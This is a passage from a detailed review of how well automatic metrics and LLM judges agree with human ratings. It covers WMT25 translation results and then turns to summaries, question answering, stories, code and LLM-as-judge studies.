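| MetricX-25-Ref | trained on human scores | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
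| COMET-22 | trained on human scores | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| sentinel-cand | trained, reads only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | trained on human scores | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| sentinel-src | trained, reads only the source | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking translation systems, statistically tied with TASER-Ref, but it did worse than all three overlap and embedding scores in the table at ranking translations of the same paragraph. COMET-22 did worse than chrF at both tasks, although part of its deficit in ranking systems arose because developers had tuned some of those systems to such metrics.

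### Chance levels and ties

A metric with no information about the systems scores roughly 0.5 at system level. The segment-level baseline is different because a metric also gets credit for declaring a tie where the raters did. The source-only sentinel in the last row of the table gives every translation of a paragraph the same score, so it ties every pair and should be right only when the raters tied too. Its score of 0.193 therefore implies that the raters tied on about 19% of pairs. A metric that ordered every pair at random would get half of the remaining 81% right and score about 0.40.

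On this scale, the best result, YiSi-1's 0.558, is modest. If YiSi-1 produced hardly any ties, it correctly ordered about 69% of the pairs on which the raters had a preference. chrF leads COMET-22 by between one and two pairs in a hundred.

The same arithmetic suggests that the language models judged single paragraphs better than their scores indicate. Claude 4 scored 0.352, which is below random ordering, but it scored 0.833 at ranking systems, which would be very unlikely if its individual scores were worse than random. Ties are a more likely explanation, since language models often give several translations the same round number and tie calibration cannot separate equal scores. Suppose a judge ties 30% of pairs, regardless of whether the raters did, and orders 75% of the others correctly when the raters had a preference. Its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.48. A metric that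 never ties gets 0.55, even if it correctly orders only 68% of the pairs where the raters had a preference.

Ties are still a defect for a program that has to choose between translations, since equal scores give it no basis for choosing. But they are probably easier to fix than poor judgement of quality. GEMBA-v2 scored 0.533 using GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than the one that scored 0.489 with the organisers' prompt.

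The metrics with the highest segment-level scores all need a reference translation, so a program can't use them to choose among candidate translations of a new text. Of the metrics that work without references, GEMBA-v2 scored highest at this level.

The other two language pairs, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no references. On these pairs, GEMBA-v2 led at system level with 0.764, compared with 0.725 for GPT-4.1. At segment level, TASER-Ref led with 0.528, and GEMBA-v2 scored 0.512. The source-only sentinel scored 0.333, so human ties were more common and random ordering would also have scored about 0.33.

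### What a metric can score without reading the source

The two sentinels are trained metrics from which the developers withhold information. If a sentinel does well, the test is too easy or rewards something other than translation quality. The source-only sentinel ranked near the bottom, as it should when researchers compare only translations of the same paragraph.

The other sentinel, sentinel-cand, scores the translation without using the source or the reference, so it can't check whether the meaning is right. It still scored 0.494 at segment level, higher than 26 of the other 44 metrics with complete results, including GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi. Lavie and colleagues say the sentinels ranked low, as they should. That is true of the overall ranking but less true of this segment-level column.

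Reading the output alone helps for some harmless reasons. A system that writes clumsy sentences probably also makes more mistakes in meaning, and a text in the wrong language is often recognisable without the source. But because the output alone helps, a segment-level score of around 0.5 is no evidence that a metric checks meaning. In the same year's challenge sets, which research teams build to expose weaknesses, metrics scored fluent text too highly when it had nothing to do with the source.

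At system level, the output-only sentinel scored 0.572, only slightly above chance, so fluency alone would not have been enough to rank the systems.

### Why simple overlap did well

Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons why the overlap scores did well, but don't decide between them. The source texts were difficult, the segments were long, there were fewer segments per language pair than in earlier years, and the languages and translation quality varied more. Difficult texts and long segments would hurt trained metrics in particular, because these had been trained mostly on ratings of single, easier sentences. Character counts aren't trained, so they can't be affected by a mismatch between training data and new texts.

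The selection of inputs may also have helped chrF, because the organisers used it to find the paragraphs on which systems differed most. The translations of these paragraphs have very different wording, which gives an overlap score more variation to measure (the reverse of range restriction).

Overlap scores also depend on good references. In five language pairs, raters ranked the human reference alone in first place. In three others (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German), it ranked in the middle, for example between 11th and 13th of 19 in English–Chinese. Average system-level agreement with raters was lower in the second group than in the first, by 0.152 for chrF and 0.163 for YiSi-1. The drop was smaller for COMET-22, which also uses the source (0.043), and for GPT-4.1, which doesn't use the reference (0.030).

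Several small language models improved by as much as 0.2 between the two groups, but this probably has little to do with references. Small models know Russian, Chinese and German well, whereas the group with good references includes Icelandic and Estonian. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of a bad reference, although the overlap and embedding scores lost much more than any other metric.

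### How large a difference has to be

A developer who has only metric scores needs to know when a difference is large enough to act on. To estimate this, Lavie and colleagues tested whether human scores differed significantly for every pair of systems in the 14 language pairs with references. They then fitted a curve that gives, for each difference in metric score, the probability that the human scores differ significantly.

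The probability reaches 80% at a lead of 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for COMET-22 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 6.1 for GPT-4.1 (on a scale from 0 to 100).

They repeated the exercise with significance tests on the metric scores. A BLEU lead of 0.87 points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, meaning that it would probably recur on similar texts. When the lead is between 0.87 and 3.0 points, one system therefore reliably gets the higher BLEU score, but raters may well see no difference or prefer the other system. For GPT-4.1, this range is 1.5 to 6.1 points. Many of the gains that developers hope to detect are this small. To detect them, developers still need human raters, though perhaps fewer if they also use a metric, which is the subject of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026).

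The thresholds are averages over 14 very different language pairs, and the organisers warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

### When metrics disagree with each other

In 2025, WMT could not afford to have people rate every entry, so Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues used automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate, usually 18 per language pair (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025). For the other systems, the automatic ranking became the official result.

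For most language pairs, the ranking combines five metrics: two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three trained metrics (MetricX-24, XCOMET and a larger version of COMETKiwi). For each metric, the organisers subtract the median score from each system's score and divide by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile, so that a few terrible systems don't widen the range used for scaling. They then average the five results with equal weights.

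For English–Egyptian Arabic, the published COMETKiwi and GPT-4.1 judge scores have a correlation of 0.76 across all 37 systems, but −0.75 among the 15 highest-ranked. Most of the agreement in the full list comes from a few very weak systems that both metrics score far below the rest. Metrics from the same family agree closely on the top 15 systems, with a correlation of 0.83 both between the two judges and between COMETKiwi and MetricX.

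The correlation is negative partly because these 15 systems were selected by their average score. A system that scores poorly on one metric needs a good score on another to get a high average, so this selection lowers the correlation. But the same selection gives −0.09 for English–Czech, which suggests an additional problem specific to Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues report that many translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. The judges' prompt names the target language because metrics without a reference can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. COMETKiwi may have given high scores to good Standard Arabic that the judges marked down.

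Because the average combines three trained metrics with only two judges, the trained metrics can outweigh the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth in the Egyptian Arabic ranking, despite getting the best score from GPT-4.1 and the second-best from Command A. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that trained metrics often correlate highly with each other. Averaging several of them therefore adds less independent evidence than their number suggests, and it doesn't remove any bias they share.

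### Languages with little data

For Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, Kocmi and colleagues dropped all five metrics because nobody had shown that they were reliable in these languages. They used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, even though they note that such scores have repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement. With only one metric, the organisers could not use disagreement between metrics as a sign that something was wrong.

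Some systems failed badly in these and other languages, producing a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri, or Latin script when asked for Serbian in Cyrillic. The automatic ranking had not flagged these failures, so the systems went on to human evaluation. Lavie and colleagues then checked which metrics could detect a catastrophic translation, defined as one with an ESA score below 10. For each metric, they chose the cut-off with the highest F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged. They did the same with the second human rater's scores for comparison.

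| F1 for catastrophic translations | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% |
| sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

On the Arabic data, 19 of the 45 metrics scored exactly 76%, including the sentinel that doesn't use the translation at all. If about 61% of the translations are catastrophic, a metric can get this score by flagging every translation as catastrophic. GEMBA-v2, one of the best metrics for ranking systems, was therefore no more useful here than flagging everything. The cut-offs were chosen using the human scores, so a company without such scores would probably do worse.

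In language pairs where few translations failed outright, even the second rater identified the failures poorly, with an F1 of 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. The two raters often disagreed about which translations in these pairs deserved a score below 10.

Scores are also hard to compare between languages. According to Lavie and colleagues, trained metrics are likely to give translations into low-resource languages lower scores, and these scores vary more. In *XQ-MEval*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) question the common practice of averaging a system's metric scores over languages, because a metric may score equally good translations differently depending on the language. According to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, Salvin and Hingmire presented a correction at the 2026 conference for one such bias, which COMET's tokeniser causes between Indic scripts. A developer can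 ignore a constant bias when comparing two systems in one language, since it affects both equally, but not when deciding whether the Bhojpuri version of a product is as good as the German one.

### Human protocols also rank systems differently

All of these tests treat one set of human scores as the truth. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had people re-rate translations to see how much the scores depend on the raters and their task. The translations covered 497 English–Russian segments from WMT's 2024 test, each in eight versions, one by a human translator and seven by the top-rated systems.

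The study compared three sets of ratings. The first came from WMT's own ESA. For the second, in-house evaluators with advanced English followed almost the same procedure. For the third, 13 professional translators used a new protocol, RATE. They assigned each error one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 to 5, then gave separate scores for accuracy (whether the meaning is right) and fluency (whether the text reads naturally).

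| | WMT's ESA | In-house ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| First place | Dubformer | Dubformer | human translator |
| Second place | Unbabel | Claude 3.5 | Dubformer |
| Third place | human translator | human translator | Claude 3.5 |

The rankings use overall scores, which for RATE are the average of accuracy and fluency. The eight versions form 28 pairs. WMT's raters and the in-house raters put 24 of these in the same order (86%), and RATE's order matched each of theirs on 25 (89%). GPT-4.1's pairwise accuracy in the 2025 test was 0.849, so it agreed with raters about as often as these groups of people agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favours GPT-4.1, because the 2025 test included weak systems that are easy to tell from the strong ones.

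Many of the reversals are between versions with nearly equal scores. On these segments, WMT's scores show no statistically significant differences among the top seven versions, whereas RATE's scores divide the eight versions into seven groups. More careful raters can therefore distinguish versions that WMT's ratings don't, and a metric that ranks the top versions differently from WMT isn't necessarily wrong.

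The scoring rule can change the ranking even when the raters and their markings stay the same. If the overall scores from WMT's raters are replaced with MQM-style penalties computed from the errors they marked, Dubformer drops from first place to fourth and the human translator rises to first. In RATE's ratings, the human translator comes first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5. Any single score has to give fluency and accuracy relative weights, and a metric trained on that score reflects those weights.

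Popov and colleagues also found that WMT's raters had marked 21% of the errors in the experts' RATE annotations, while GEMBA-MQM, an automatic error detector that uses GPT-4o, had marked 44% and the in-house raters 52%. By this measure, the automatic detector was closer to the experts than WMT's hurried raters were. But these percentages don't count false alarms, so a rater or metric can score higher just by marking more text.

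The study can't separate the effect of the protocol from that of the raters, since different people used each protocol. Popov and colleagues suspect that the choice of raters matters more, because two groups using nearly the same ESA procedure differed so much. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose own system is among the seven, although it came fourth or fifth in all three rankings. They studied just one language pair, in which translation systems are already very good. A quick rating is more likely to be enough for Bhojpuri or Maasai, where the differences between systems are larger.

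### The 2026 test

WMT presented its next round of results in Budapest on 28–29 October 2026. Machine Translate's programme lists the organisers' paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In 2025, the organisers' five judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had scored only 0.53 to 0.67 at system level. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports similar progress. With a single prompt, open models with under 30 billion parameters agreed with human system rankings better than traditional neural metrics did. A company can run such a model on its own computers, which saves money and keeps confidential documents in-house.

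Applying conclusions from 2025 to WMT26 (2026) is risky because the design changed in several ways. WMT26 covered 21 language pairs, eleven of them new, and used contrastive ESA as the target. Translators no longer wrote references from scratch. People corrected machine translations, or a program generated or selected the reference. This could distort overlap scores such as chrF in particular, because a corrected machine translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so the scores would favour that system and others with similar output.

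Entrants in the new task of detecting error-free translations had to choose a cut-off for their metric's scores without any contrastive ESA ratings to guide them. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) first looked for prompts whose scores separated good and bad translations well over all possible cut-offs. Such prompts can still differ in how sharply performance falls when the cut-off is slightly wrong, so they preferred a prompt whose performance had a broad plateau, even if another had a slightly higher peak on the 2025 data. A company that adopts a metric for its own documents has the same problem until people have rated some of them.

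## Summaries, stories, answers and code: how agreement changes with the task

Summaries, answers and stories leave the writer more freedom than translations do, and a metric that agrees with raters on one of these tasks can fail on another. BLEU's developers validated it on Chinese–English translation, and ROUGE's developer used news summaries from 2001 to 2003. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of later attempts to reproduce this agreement on other data, which had inconsistent results.

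Studies even disagree about which version of ROUGE is best. In one test on news summaries, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, agreed least with human raters, and ROUGE-4, which counts runs of four words, agreed most. In a later test on other data, ROUGE-1 agreed most. For weather forecasts, most metrics matched ratings of fluency better than ratings of accuracy, but an earlier study of paraphrases found that metrics matched ratings of content better than ratings of fluency. These studies also used different raters, references and systems, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the conflicting results.

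### Short answers and long answers

Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared tasks within one experiment, using the same three bilingual raters throughout. They took 15 examples from each of 20 tasks and had fine-tuned versions of three small language models answer them in English and Swedish. The raters scored the correctness of every answer from 1 to 3, and the study used the majority score. The table shows tie-calibrated accuracy on the English tasks.

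| Metric | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge, given a reference answer | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 judge, no reference answer | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Short answers are mostly labels or single words, so a correct answer almost always matches the reference word for word. Tasks with long answers include writing a title, where many good answers share hardly any words with the single reference sentence. ROUGE-L gives those answers low scores, and GPT-4 also graded them too strictly when it was given a reference.

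Human ratings tied on 56% of pairs on average, so a dummy metric that labels every pair a tie would score about 0.56 over all the English tasks. ROUGE-L scored 0.75 overall. GPT-4 without references scored only 0.62, mainly because it rated wrong answers too highly.

ROUGE-L has a weakness on short answers too. In one task, the possible answers are "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any two of these labels share two of their three words, so a wrong label still scores 0.66, and a model that chose a wrong label every time would average 66%. Right answers score higher than wrong ones, so ROUGE-L can be used to compare models on this task. But its average is a poor measure of how often a model is right, and averaging it with scores from other tasks makes the total hard to interpret.

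Some tasks require the opposite of what a similarity score rewards. One task was to paraphrase a question while changing as much of it as possible. GPT-4 often gave full marks to answers that only replaced "bring" with "take". BERTScore had a similar problem on a related task because it measures closeness in meaning and doesn't measure whether enough words have changed.

In Swedish, ROUGE-L's accuracy was 0.07 lower. The models sometimes answered with a synonym of the required label, such as "sannolikt" (probable) for "troligt" (likely). Today's models probably make fewer of these formatting mistakes, but a text can still have many good titles, even with better models.

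### Summaries depend on the reference

Summaries fall between these extremes, since the source document limits the content but not the wording. ROUGE has long been the standard metric for them, but its ability to rank summarisation systems has never been certain. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. The researchers drew many random samples of systems and documents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the metric's correlation with human scores for each sample. The middle 95% of these correlations formed the confidence interval.

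For 16 systems that summarised 100 news articles, the confidence interval for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation with human judgement ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 might therefore put 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. On an older test with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74, which corresponds to 13% to 26% of pairs in the wrong order.

To test the method, the researchers calculated an interval from half of the systems and documents and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. On the news data, it did 98% of the time when the interval allowed for the choice of both systems and documents, but only 70% of the time when it allowed for the choice of documents alone. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from having few systems.

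A second set of human scores for the same kind of news articles gave higher correlations and narrower intervals. Deutsch and colleagues suspect it was an easier test, because the researchers who collected it deliberately included both good and bad summaries.

*References Matter* (2025) examines another source of uncertainty, which is who wrote the reference. It uses three datasets with several human summaries per document. When one human summary is scored against the others, ROUGE-L averages only 25 to 29 points out of 100. The researchers then picked one reference per document at random, ranked the summarisation systems, and repeated this 100 times. With ROUGE and BLEU, the rankings had very weak to moderate correlations with one another, and some pairs correlated negatively. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings.

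For 48 documents in 12 genres, three master's students also rated four summaries by language models and five by people. The language models' summaries usually got higher ratings. For coherence, for example, Claude 3.5's averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the human ones 4.54. A metric based on similarity to a reference can't show that an output is better than the reference, and the improvements may even lower the score. The metrics' correlations with the students' ratings were weak or absent, partly because the four models were so close in quality. Better references can help. Oliva and colleagues describe a study in which ROUGE-L followed ratings of faithfulness more closely after freelance writers supplied new reference summaries.

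ROUGE also does badly outside news. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (Cohan and Goharian, 2016) found it unreliable for scientific papers. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics on more than 1,500 rated summaries from seven datasets, which included scientific, legal and government documents of up to 27,000 words. ROUGE and BLEU had weak or negative correlations with the ratings. LLM judges and metrics built for summarisation did much better, especially on language quality.

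### Fluent errors in question answering

In *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, Junqueira and Moreira (2026) had four models answer 50 Portuguese questions about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change. Each model could use a supporting text. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several criteria.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Correctness (raters) | Completeness (raters) |
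|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-3 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 4.74 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.46 | 0.80 | 4.71 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.81 | 4.57 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.79 | 4.46 | 4.14 |

Both metrics ranked Sabiá-3 last, while the raters ranked it first. Of the six pairs of models, the metrics agreed with the correctness ratings on the order of two and with the completeness ratings on the order of one. The prompt had asked for no more than one short sentence, and Sabiá-3 tended to write longer answers. Words that aren't in the reference lower an overlap score, but the raters liked the extra detail. However, the raters' criteria didn't include obeying the length limit, which a developer may care about.

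In one study, the correlations of ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore with human ratings of correctness were all between −0.04 and 0.04 on single answers. A GPT-4o judge reached 0.15 for correctness and 0.38 for completeness. The study was a hard test for any metric, because most answers were good and the raters agreed only slightly to moderately (kappa of 0.13 to 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement). If kappa is treated as the correlation between two raters, this disagreement would limit even a perfect metric to a correlation between 0.56 and 0.87. Rater disagreement alone therefore can't explain correlations near zero, though the narrow range of answer quality probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

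One question was about the location of an oil well. The reference answer was Mossoró, in Brazil, but one model's answer was that the text did not specify the location. The raters gave this answer low scores, but the GPT-4o judge gave it full marks on every criterion. BERTScore gave it about 0.59, which was low compared with the models' average of about 0.8, though Junqueira and Moreira criticise BERTScore for this score too. The judge's mistake is more serious, because nothing in its scores would lead a developer to look at the answer again.

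### Stories and emotions

A story prompt has no correct answer, so researchers often measure properties of the text that might go with creativity. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested seven such scores on 200 short stories, half written by Reddit users and half by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them.

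The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording doesn't occur in a huge collection of web pages. Its correlation with the creativity ratings was 0.07. Perplexity, which is high when a text is unpredictable, correlated at −0.23 with how well readers thought the story worked. The highest positive correlation between any score and any quality was 0.29, for repetitive grammar and richness of detail. These scores measure how unusual the words and sentence patterns are, but a story told in ordinary sentences can have an original plot, and random words would be unusual without being creative.

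The human scores are rough. Each story got only 2.2 ratings on average, which lowers every correlation. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in machine-translated Italian. Each story had its own prompt, so the study doesn't test whether a metric could choose the best of several stories for the same prompt.

The researchers also used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. It gave all 100 AI stories 5 out of 5 for creativity, so its scores could not be used to rank them. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. The novelty scores clearly support this, since the judge scored AI stories 0.70 points above human ones and the readers only 0.15 points. But for overall creativity the gaps were almost the same, 0.10 and 0.11 points. Among the human-written stories, the judge's Kendall correlation with readers was 0.23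 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and a stronger judge might do better.

Changing the judge's set-up can also help. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the judge a reference story and has it analyse each candidate before rating it. This method agreed with human assessments on 75% of pairs, but it can't separate candidates that are all far worse than the reference.

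For emotional writing, how a developer uses a judge model can matter more than which model they choose. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Emotional Text Generation in LLMs* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) compared 13 metrics with human evaluations of text from five language models. Two of the metrics used the same small model, gpt-5-nano. The emotion recognition score correlated with the human evaluations at more than 0.99, but the emotion absolute score correlated negatively. A developer who picked the second metric because gpt-5-nano had worked well in the first would tend to prefer the writing that people rated lower.

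A correlation of 0.99 is rare for single texts, so it was probably calculated from the average scores of the five models. If so, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval from 0.85 to nearly 1. That would be good evidence for ranking similar models, but not for choosing between two texts.

### Code that looks right

Code can be judged more objectively because a computer can run it. Developers sometimes score it by text similarity instead, for instance when they have no tests. Changing "<" to "<=" in a loop leaves almost all of the text the same but can make the program read past the end of a list. Replacing the whole loop with a library function changes most of the text and may not affect the result.

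*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) measures the second problem on 1,000 pairs of programs, each a slow and a fast version that do the same thing. A metric of correctness should therefore not give higher scores to the pairs that look more alike. But CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of syntax and data flow to BLEU, had a correlation of 0.87 with surface similarity. The correlation was about 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, which compares embeddings, and 0.59 for CrystalBLEU. It was lowest, at 0.35, for CodeScore, which was trained on data with test cases, according to *CODE-DITING* (2025).

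*Beyond BLEU* (2026) tested a model that translated low-level machine instructions back into source code. The researchers compiled this code, compared the new instructions with the originals, and checked whether the program still gave the right result. Programs with a BLEU score above 0.9 frequently failed this last check, while programs below 0.7 often passed.

Similarity may still be useful for comparing models. In *PROBE* (2026), CodeBLEU averages broadly followed the models' rates of correct programs. The researchers compared each program with every available solution and kept the highest score, which reduces the penalty for choosing an unusual approach. Even so, they don't consider CodeBLEU a replacement for running the code. (Tests have gaps of their own, since a reviewer may reject a program that passes them.)

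Written comments on code can't be tested by running them. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.22 between BLEU and human scores for generated code reviews. Two reviewers can describe the same bug in completely different words, so the problem is again that many answers are valid.

### Fitting a metric to the task

An obvious response to these failures is to fit a metric to each task instead of borrowing one. Training a metric on human judgements in general is not enough. Nimah, Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis* that UniEval, a metric trained to match several human criteria, was not always better than BLEU or BERTScore, particularly when models had to write text with specified properties.

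*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the fitting with fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model first writes 17 judge prompts for the task, some with a single criterion and some with a detailed rubric. The program adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics and selects the 30 that seem most relevant. It then uses regression to find the five that best predict the human ratings and combines them into a weighted score. The table shows Kendall correlations with human responses, using Qwen3-32B as the judge model.

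| Outputs and human response | Best existing metric | Plain LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences, scored 1–100 | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chat answers, rated 1–5 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions, thumbs up or down | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions, accepted or rejected | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans, rated 1–5 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

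The fitted metric came first on every task, but its gains over the best alternative were often small. On four of the five tasks, its 95% interval overlaps with that of the plain judge. The intervals reflect only the variation between five runs on the same data, so they understate the uncertainty on small datasets such as travel plans, which had only 72 rated examples in total.

The correlations are also modest in absolute terms. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.382 means that the metric orders 69% of pairs correctly, and 0.145 means 57%. More ratings would probably not help much, because the correlation levelled off at about 80 ratings. The candidate metrics may not measure some of what people respond to. For example, whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion can depend on what they were about to type.

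With very few ratings, fitting can make a metric worse. When Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge model, the fitted metric for travel plans had a correlation of −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the plain judge. The regression had only 37 training examples, few enough for some metrics to match the ratings by coincidence. An older method that only combines existing metrics had an even lower correlation, −0.214, on product descriptions. With fewer than 80 ratings, the researchers therefore leave out existing metrics and use only the newly written judge prompts.

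To test the metric, a developer also needs ratings that were not used to fit it. With 50 such ratings, a measured Kendall correlation of 0.38 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.53, so the metric might order from 60% to 77% of pairs correctly. That range is too wide to justify using the metric to choose individual outputs, although a metric at this level could still rank systems well if its errors average out.

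Fitted metrics are better at detecting obvious damage. When a language model was told to make outputs worse, the metrics gave the worsened outputs lower scores in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. A company could use such a metric to check for obvious damage after changing its product. But it has to refit the metric if it changes the judge model, because metrics fitted with one model agreed less well with people when they were run with another.

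## Language models as judges, compared with human judges

Many developers lack the human ratings needed to fit a metric to each task, so they usually prompt a strong language model to judge open-ended answers. The best-known argument for this is a 2023 finding that an LLM judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Later studies support this finding for some tasks and contradict it for others, and the result depends heavily on how researchers measure agreement.

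### Single scores, pairs and rubrics

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. A short prompt might be: "Here are a question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is more accurate and helpful? Ignore their order and length. Explain your choice briefly, then write A, B or tie." In single scoring, the judge grades one answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10.

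*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and grading each one separately. Comparing 20 models in pairs takes 190 comparisons per question, whereas grading them separately takes 20 grades. But separate grading may miss small differences between answers, and the grades can shift when a developer replaces the judge model.

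In rubric grading, the judge rates several criteria separately. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had model judges rate answers from 1 to 7 for naturalness, coherence and following the instruction, with the same guidelines as the human raters. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses rubrics made up of yes-or-no checks, such as whether a calculated value is within a tolerance.

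Wrong answers can mislead a language model judge even on questions it can solve. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the question first, it failed 6 times, often because it repeated a mistake from the answers it was judging. They then had it solve each question separately and put that solution in the judge's prompt, which reduced the failures to 3.

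### The claim from MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to maths. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed. The table shows agreement on the first turn.

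| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% |
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% |

The famous figures in the second row cover only the comparisons in which both judges picked a winner, which is 64% of those between GPT-4 and a person. In the first row, GPT-4 still agrees with a person as often as a second person does, but two people give different verdicts more than a third of the time. A model can therefore agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be an unreliable guide to what a particular person will prefer.

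The six models also differed greatly in quality, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. With ties excluded, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people close to 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs of models, but about 70% of the time on the most similar pairs.

### How often people agree with each other

Raw agreement can be high even when a judge is nearly useless. Suppose a person and a judge each accept 88 of 100 answers and reject 12. They both accept 78 of the answers and both reject 2, so they agree on 80%. If the judge had picked its 12 rejections at random, the two would still agree on 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 79% on average. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

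κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge and the person agreed on 80% of the answers, but chance alone would produce 78.9% agreement, so κ is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.05, barely above chance. The judge rejected only 2 of the 12 answers that the person rejected. If both had accepted half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a κ of 0.60.

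In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model judge and a human rater graded legal summaries. On one criterion, they agreed exactly on 78.6% of the 28 ratings, but κ was −0.11. κ is very unstable with so few ratings, almost all in the same category. The sample contained too few poor summaries to test whether the model could detect one.

The next table shows how much human agreement varies. The first row comes from *MKA*, and the others from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). Fleiss's kappa is a version of κ used for more than two raters.

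| What people judged | Raters | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether work meets factual criteria | experts | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | crowd workers | 86% | 0.74 |
| How articles frame climate change | trained annotators | 79% | 0.57 |
| Emotional support in chatbot answers | experts | 69% | 0.53 |
| The better of two conversations (MT-Bench) | experts | 66% | 0.49 |
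| Relationship between two words, 16 types | crowd workers | 33% | 0.26 |

Expertise alone doesn't produce agreement. Crowd workers agreed more about restaurant reviews than experts did about chat answers, probably because a review usually makes its author's opinion obvious.

How closely a language model judge agrees with human ratings depends partly on who the raters are. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found that the graded scores of all the models they tested correlated better with lay raters' scores than with experts'. They suggest that lay raters may rely more on surface features, as models do, but they didn't test this explanation. A developer who uses crowd workers' ratings to validate a model that judges medical answers may therefore overestimate its agreement with doctors.

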